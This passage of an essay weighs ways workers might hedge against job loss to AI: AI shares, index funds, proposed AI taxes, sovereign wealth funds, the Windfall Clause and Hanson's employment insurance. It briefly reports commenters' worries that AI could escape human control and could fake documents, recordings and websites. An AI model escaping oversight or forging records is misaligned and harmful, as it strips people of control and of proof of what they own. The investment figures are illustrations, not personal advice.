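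I wouldn't put much weight on this, because few people knew in 2023 which company's shares to buy, and the report identifies AI only as a possible cause of the missing jobs. The report also found that the gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. Graduates who can't find a first job have usually had no wages to invest, so knowing which shares to buy wouldn't have helped them.

### A broad fund or a few AI shares

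In the four-outcome table, AI shares beat the broad fund by $67,000 when listed AI companies profit from displacement, and trail it by $3,000 to $13,000 otherwise. That looks like a good trade for someone who mainly fears displacement, but the figures are for AI shares as a group, and a worker who buys two or three of them may get a very different result.

Shares in AI companies often move in opposite directions. On 23 November, chip and data-centre shares surged on news of Huang's return while Anthropic slid (Moadel, *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, 2026). On 4 December, Nvidia fell 7.8% and the chip makers AMD and Broadcom fell about as much, yet Anthropic reached a record $124.17 during the day (TMTPost, *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨*, 2026). Oracle, which rents out data centres for AI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp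 drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026). Anyone who bought Oracle as an AI hedge during those three years and held on had lost money, before counting dividends, while Nvidia's owners did very well.

The worker with $50,000 would have lost about $23,800, nearly five months' pay, by holding Nvidia through the sell-off up to 20 November. The loss would have been about $9,000 in a fund tracking the Nasdaq Composite and $5,800 in one tracking the S&P 500. The largest AI companies make up so much of the S&P 500 that the index fell 1.5% on 4 December even though most of its companies rose. A worker with an ordinary retirement fund therefore already has a sizeable AI holding, and buying Nvidia adds to it.

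A worker who loses a job may also have to sell shares when the price is low. Someone who bought Anthropic at $115.10 would have lost a third of the investment by selling at the low on 24 November to pay rent, but would have made 5% by waiting until 3 December. Displaced workers are the least able to wait, so they need to keep part of their savings in something steadier than AI shares, which leaves even less for the hedge.

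## Would owners keep the gains, and could collective ownership do better?

AI shares can help a worker after AGI only if the worker still owns them and money still buys things. Many readers who replied to the LessWrong essay on capital after AGI doubted one or the other. Some thought savings would make no difference, some expected the gains to go to other assets, and some expected small owners to lose their shares.

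### Whether savings will matter

Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* reports that Elon Musk told a podcast audience not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, because AI will make everything so cheap. The LessWrong version of the argument adds that shareholders may be dead if AI escapes human control or countries go to war over it. If a small group controls AGI, it may share out wealth among its favourites, whatever anyone else had saved. If all goes well, people might buy planets for the price of a house, and someone with half a planet would live about as well as someone with a whole one.

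Other commenters replied that people should plan for the outcomes in which savings make a difference. A worker who sees a 40% chance of utopia or catastrophe should count a dollar saved for that period as worth about 60 cents. That justifies saving somewhat less, but not saving nothing.

The argument also doesn't apply to the years before AGI. A payroll clerk who lost their job to ordinary software in 2029 would still have rent to pay, and would regret having taken Musk's advice.

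If AGI arrives and property rights survive, even a small holding might grow into a large one. In Korinek and Suh's AGI simulations, the economy eventually grows 18% a year. At that rate, the $12,600 in shares that a typical shareholding family in the poorer half of Americans owns would become about $345,000 in 20 years. But $12,600 is only two and a half months of the clerk's pay, so a family that had lost its wages would probably sell the shares long before then.

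### Where the value might go

One LessWrong commenter predicted that "capital" would become a useless category because, once AI can do most work cheaply, companies would pay the most for whatever still limits production, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. In a separate discussion, a commenter expected landowners to collect most of the income because nobody can produce more land.

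The essay's writer answered that chip factories and power stations are capital too. That is a good argument for owning capital in general, but a weak one for owning AI developers, whose product would have become cheap. A broad fund holds many of the companies that own the scarce inputs, though not much land. Workers who own their homes already own some land, but it could lose value if the jobs that drew people to the area disappear.

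### How small owners could lose their shares

A company's insiders can legally take value from small shareholders. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion sells its insiders 25% more shares at half price. The company receives $125 billion, but the old shareholders now own only 80% of it. Their stake is worth $900 billion, a tenth less than before. If the insiders had paid full price, the old shareholders would have lost nothing. Courts can block such deals, but small shareholders can rarely outvote the insiders, especially when founders hold most of the votes.

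Another LessWrong essay, about the difficulty of keeping capital, compared small owners to French nobles who lose their property by due process because their rivals have made the kingdom's laws so complicated. It also raised the concern that AI would fake documents, recordings and whole websites so well that people could no longer prove what they owned. On this view, investments protect people only if humanity survives, people stay in control of AI, and institutions can still establish who owns what. Banks and share registries have strong reasons to solve the problem of fakes, since large investors depend on the same records.

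Governments can also take property outright. The US constitution requires fair compensation, but that may not protect the gain on a hedge in a crisis. In 1933 the US government made people hand over most of their gold at $20.67 an ounce, and the following year it raised the official price to $35. Americans who had bought gold to protect themselves got their money back but missed the 69% rise.

Rich democracies usually protect property, and more than half of American families own some stock, so a government that seized shares would anger many voters. The economist Robin Hanson argues that owners of capital tend to enforce property rights, so owning some is safer than relying on voters' generosity. But if AI makes the state less dependent on its people, as predicted in the original LessWrong essay, small shareholders lose influence along with everyone else, and their best protection may be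 that rich owners need the same property laws.

### When a tax helps a small shareholder

A tax on AI profits reduces what the shares pay, but it can leave a displaced worker better off. If the $50,000 stake tripled and the government took an extra 20% of the gain, the worker would lose $20,000. If the tax funded a benefit of $1,000 a month for people displaced by AI, the worker would be ahead after 20 months out of work. If the government instead seized the shares and funded no benefit, the worker would lose the hedge as well as the wage.

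*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for Congress that would tax data centres, chip buyers, AI companies or employers who automate. A tax on employers who automate might slow job displacement, whereas a tax on AI companies' profits mostly reduces what their shareholders receive. If investors expect a tax, they pay less for the shares, so someone who buys now bears less of it than someone who bought years ago.

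The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, comes closest to a seizure. It would make the largest AI companies hand half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a government owns. Fortune (2026) reports that the act would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. At current prices, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office.

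That works out at about $20,600 of stock for each American. If the act covered all of the worker's $50,000 of AI shares, the worker would lose half, or $25,000, which is about $4,400 more than one person's portion of the fund. Anyone with less than about $41,000 of AI shares would gain more than they lost. A single person with the typical $12,600 holding, a third of it in AI, would lose $2,100, and two or three annual payments would make up for that. But nobody could sell their portion of the fund to get through a year without work, so it would be less useful to a displaced worker than shares of the same value.

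### Mission hedging and the ethics of owning AI shares

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, discuss a related strategy called mission hedging. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued that a charity may do best by investing in the companies it opposes, because they prosper when the problem is worst and the charity most needs money. Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes. For example, an AI safety charity could buy AI shares so that it would have more to spend if AI advanced quickly.

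The clerk and the charity could own the same shares for different purposes. If AI companies thrived and the clerk kept the job, the charity would have money when it needed it, and the clerk would have an unexpected gain. If cheap AI replaced the clerk without making shareholders rich, the clerk's hedge would fail, but the charity might not need the money. The charity also has to sell before AGI arrives, because money may do little for AI safety afterward.

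Critics worry that buying AI shares speeds up AI. The money spent on existing shares goes to their previous owner, not the company, but a higher share price helps the company raise money and hire people with stock. AI companies are raising a lot of money. Alphabet said in 2026 that it would increase its share offerings to $84.75 billion, according to The Financial Express. One worker's $50,000 makes no practical difference to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The objection is more serious against encouraging all workers to hedge this way, since 50 million people investing $10,000 each would put in $500 billion.

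Owning AI shares might also bias people against rules that would reduce AI profits. This matters much more for an official who writes those rules than for a payroll clerk, who also has a job to protect. Governments that own AI shares have the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that a government with a stake focuses more on making its investment pay off than on protecting the public.

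### Schemes for people without savings

The most direct way to help workers who can't afford a hedge is to provide one for them. In 2020, a group led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed a voluntary pledge by AI companies, and in 2021 Sam Altman proposed a national fund. Hanson has proposed an insurance contract, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Mark Kelly introduced tax bills in 2026.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment |
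|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Large companies and landowners | Every American adult | Nothing, it pays every year |
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of large AI companies | Everyone in America | Nothing, it pays every year |
| Casar's bill | Large AI companies | People hired for public jobs | Starts at once, grows with unemployment |
| Kelly's bill | The largest technology companies | Unemployed people and workers in training | Mostly losing a job |
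| Windfall Clause | AI companies that have signed it | Humanity broadly, through donations | Enormous profits |
| Hanson's insurance | Workers, or someone on their behalf | Whoever holds the contracts | Most people stopping work within ten years |

Altman proposed the American Equity Fund in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay, in cash, 2.5% of the value of their land. Altman assumed that American companies and land, then worth about $80 trillion, would double in value in ten years, and that the tax would reduce the resulting value by 15%. Each of 250 million adults would then receive about $13,500 a year.

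For the $60,000 clerk, the $13,500 payment would replace three-quarters of the income lost to a 30% pay cut, or less than a quarter of the full wage if the job disappeared. The tax on $50,000 of shares would be $1,250 in the first year, so small shareholders would gain far more than they lost. Long-term investors would lose more, because giving up 2.5% every year for 20 years would leave them with 60% of their original stake. The payment depends on high asset prices and would shrink in a crash like the one in autumn 2026. Companies might also move abroad, and valuing private companies and land every year would cause frequent disputes.

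Nobody has enacted the fund, but AI companies have revived parts of the idea. In April 2026 OpenAI, which Altman runs, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would include citizens who own no investments (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). Anthropic said it was exploring a "digital dividend". By July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

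Stakes like these would do little for a displaced worker. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. That is about $176 per American, and a 5% annual payout would give each person about $9. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may themselves want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with a large stake would have a reason never to let those companies fail.

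### What Alaska's fund pays

Alaska has put oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, puts the fund at $91 billion and the dividend at more than $3,200 in 2022 and $1,200 in 2026. The fund holds roughly $123,000 per resident, so the 2026 dividend is about 1% of that amount. The state also uses the fund to support its budget. Norway's much larger fund helps finance public services and pays no individual dividends.

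Sanders's fund would have a sixth as much money per person as Alaska's, so it would need to pay out 5% a year to give each American $1,000. If Congress paid out the same share of the fund as Alaska does, each American would get about $200 a year. AI companies prefer to spend their cash on growth, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anything. It would then shrink whenever share prices rose by a smaller percentage than it paid out.

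About seven in ten Americans surveyed in June 2026 supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a sovereign wealth fund. But Schena, who has studied these funds for nearly 20 years, notes that the Trump administration has made little progress on the national fund it first suggested in February 2025. The administration has instead bought stakes in individual companies, and no rule directs the income to people who lose work to AI.

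### Taxes that pay for jobs and benefits

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would pay people to build housing, modernise infrastructure and provide child and elder care. AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the small pieces of text or other data that models process) and 3% of their AI revenue, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5%.

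The rising rate makes this a better hedge than a flat dividend, because the programme grows when workers need it. But the programme would start small. OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion would yield $1.5 billion at 3%, which would pay 25,000 people the clerk's salary and leave nothing for materials. The unemployment rate is also an unreliable trigger, because it doesn't count people who have given up looking for work. In November 2026 the rate fell even though employers were cutting jobs.

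Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). A clerk with no savings would get the money soon after losing a job. But American unemployment benefits usually stop within about six months, and someone who takes a new job at 30% less pay normally gets nothing more.

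Casar's bill went to two House committees, according to U.S. Congress records. Casar's, Kelly's and Sanders's bills will all lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first.

### The Windfall Clause

A company that signs a Windfall Clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind profits on the scale of 1% of the world's economic output, now about $1.2 trillion a year. Signing costs a company little today because it will probably never earn that much, but the promise would be binding if it did.

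Suppose a company made profits equal to 2% of world output and had promised to give away half of any profits above 1%. It would give away about $600 billion, or $73 per person worldwide. The clerk would get a useful amount only if the money went mainly to displaced workers or the company grew much larger. If competition kept AI profits low, no company would reach the threshold, however many people lost their jobs. A company that rich might also find ways to report lower profits or break its promise.

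No leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI had a related limit that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, but dropped it when it restructured in 2025.

### Hanson's insurance

Hanson wants workers to buy insurance that pays if machines take most jobs within a short time. An ordinary insurer would go bankrupt if all its customers claimed at once. Hanson avoids this by splitting an investment, such as a share in a global index fund, into two contracts. The holder of one gets the share if, for example, the proportion of adults in the labour force drops from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, and the holder of the other gets it if that doesn't happen by an agreed date. The seller takes no risk because the share goes to one of the two holders either way.

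Workers would buy the contract that pays in a jobs collapse, and investors who think a collapse unlikely would buy the other contract at a discount. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, which is a fair price for covering one year's wages. But a worker with 20 working years left would lose about $446,000 in future pay, and insuring all of it would cost about $4,500 in the first year. The cost would be lower if the funds behind the contracts rose sharply in value after automation, because the worker would need fewer contracts.

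These contracts would be a much more precise hedge than AI shares because they pay when work disappears, whichever companies profit. But a clerk who lost a job while most people still had theirs might get nothing. Hanson argues that the contracts would rise in price as a collapse in employment looked more likely, so people who lost their jobs early could sell their contracts. That would help the clerk only if investors saw the layoff as a sign of wider job losses.

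A worker with no savings would need help paying the premiums, and Hanson suggests that technology companies could buy contracts for their employees, or cities for their residents. American regulations may forbid selling such contracts to ordinary workers. Hanson has promoted the idea for years but has not persuaded anyone to set it up, even people who say they are very worried about AI.
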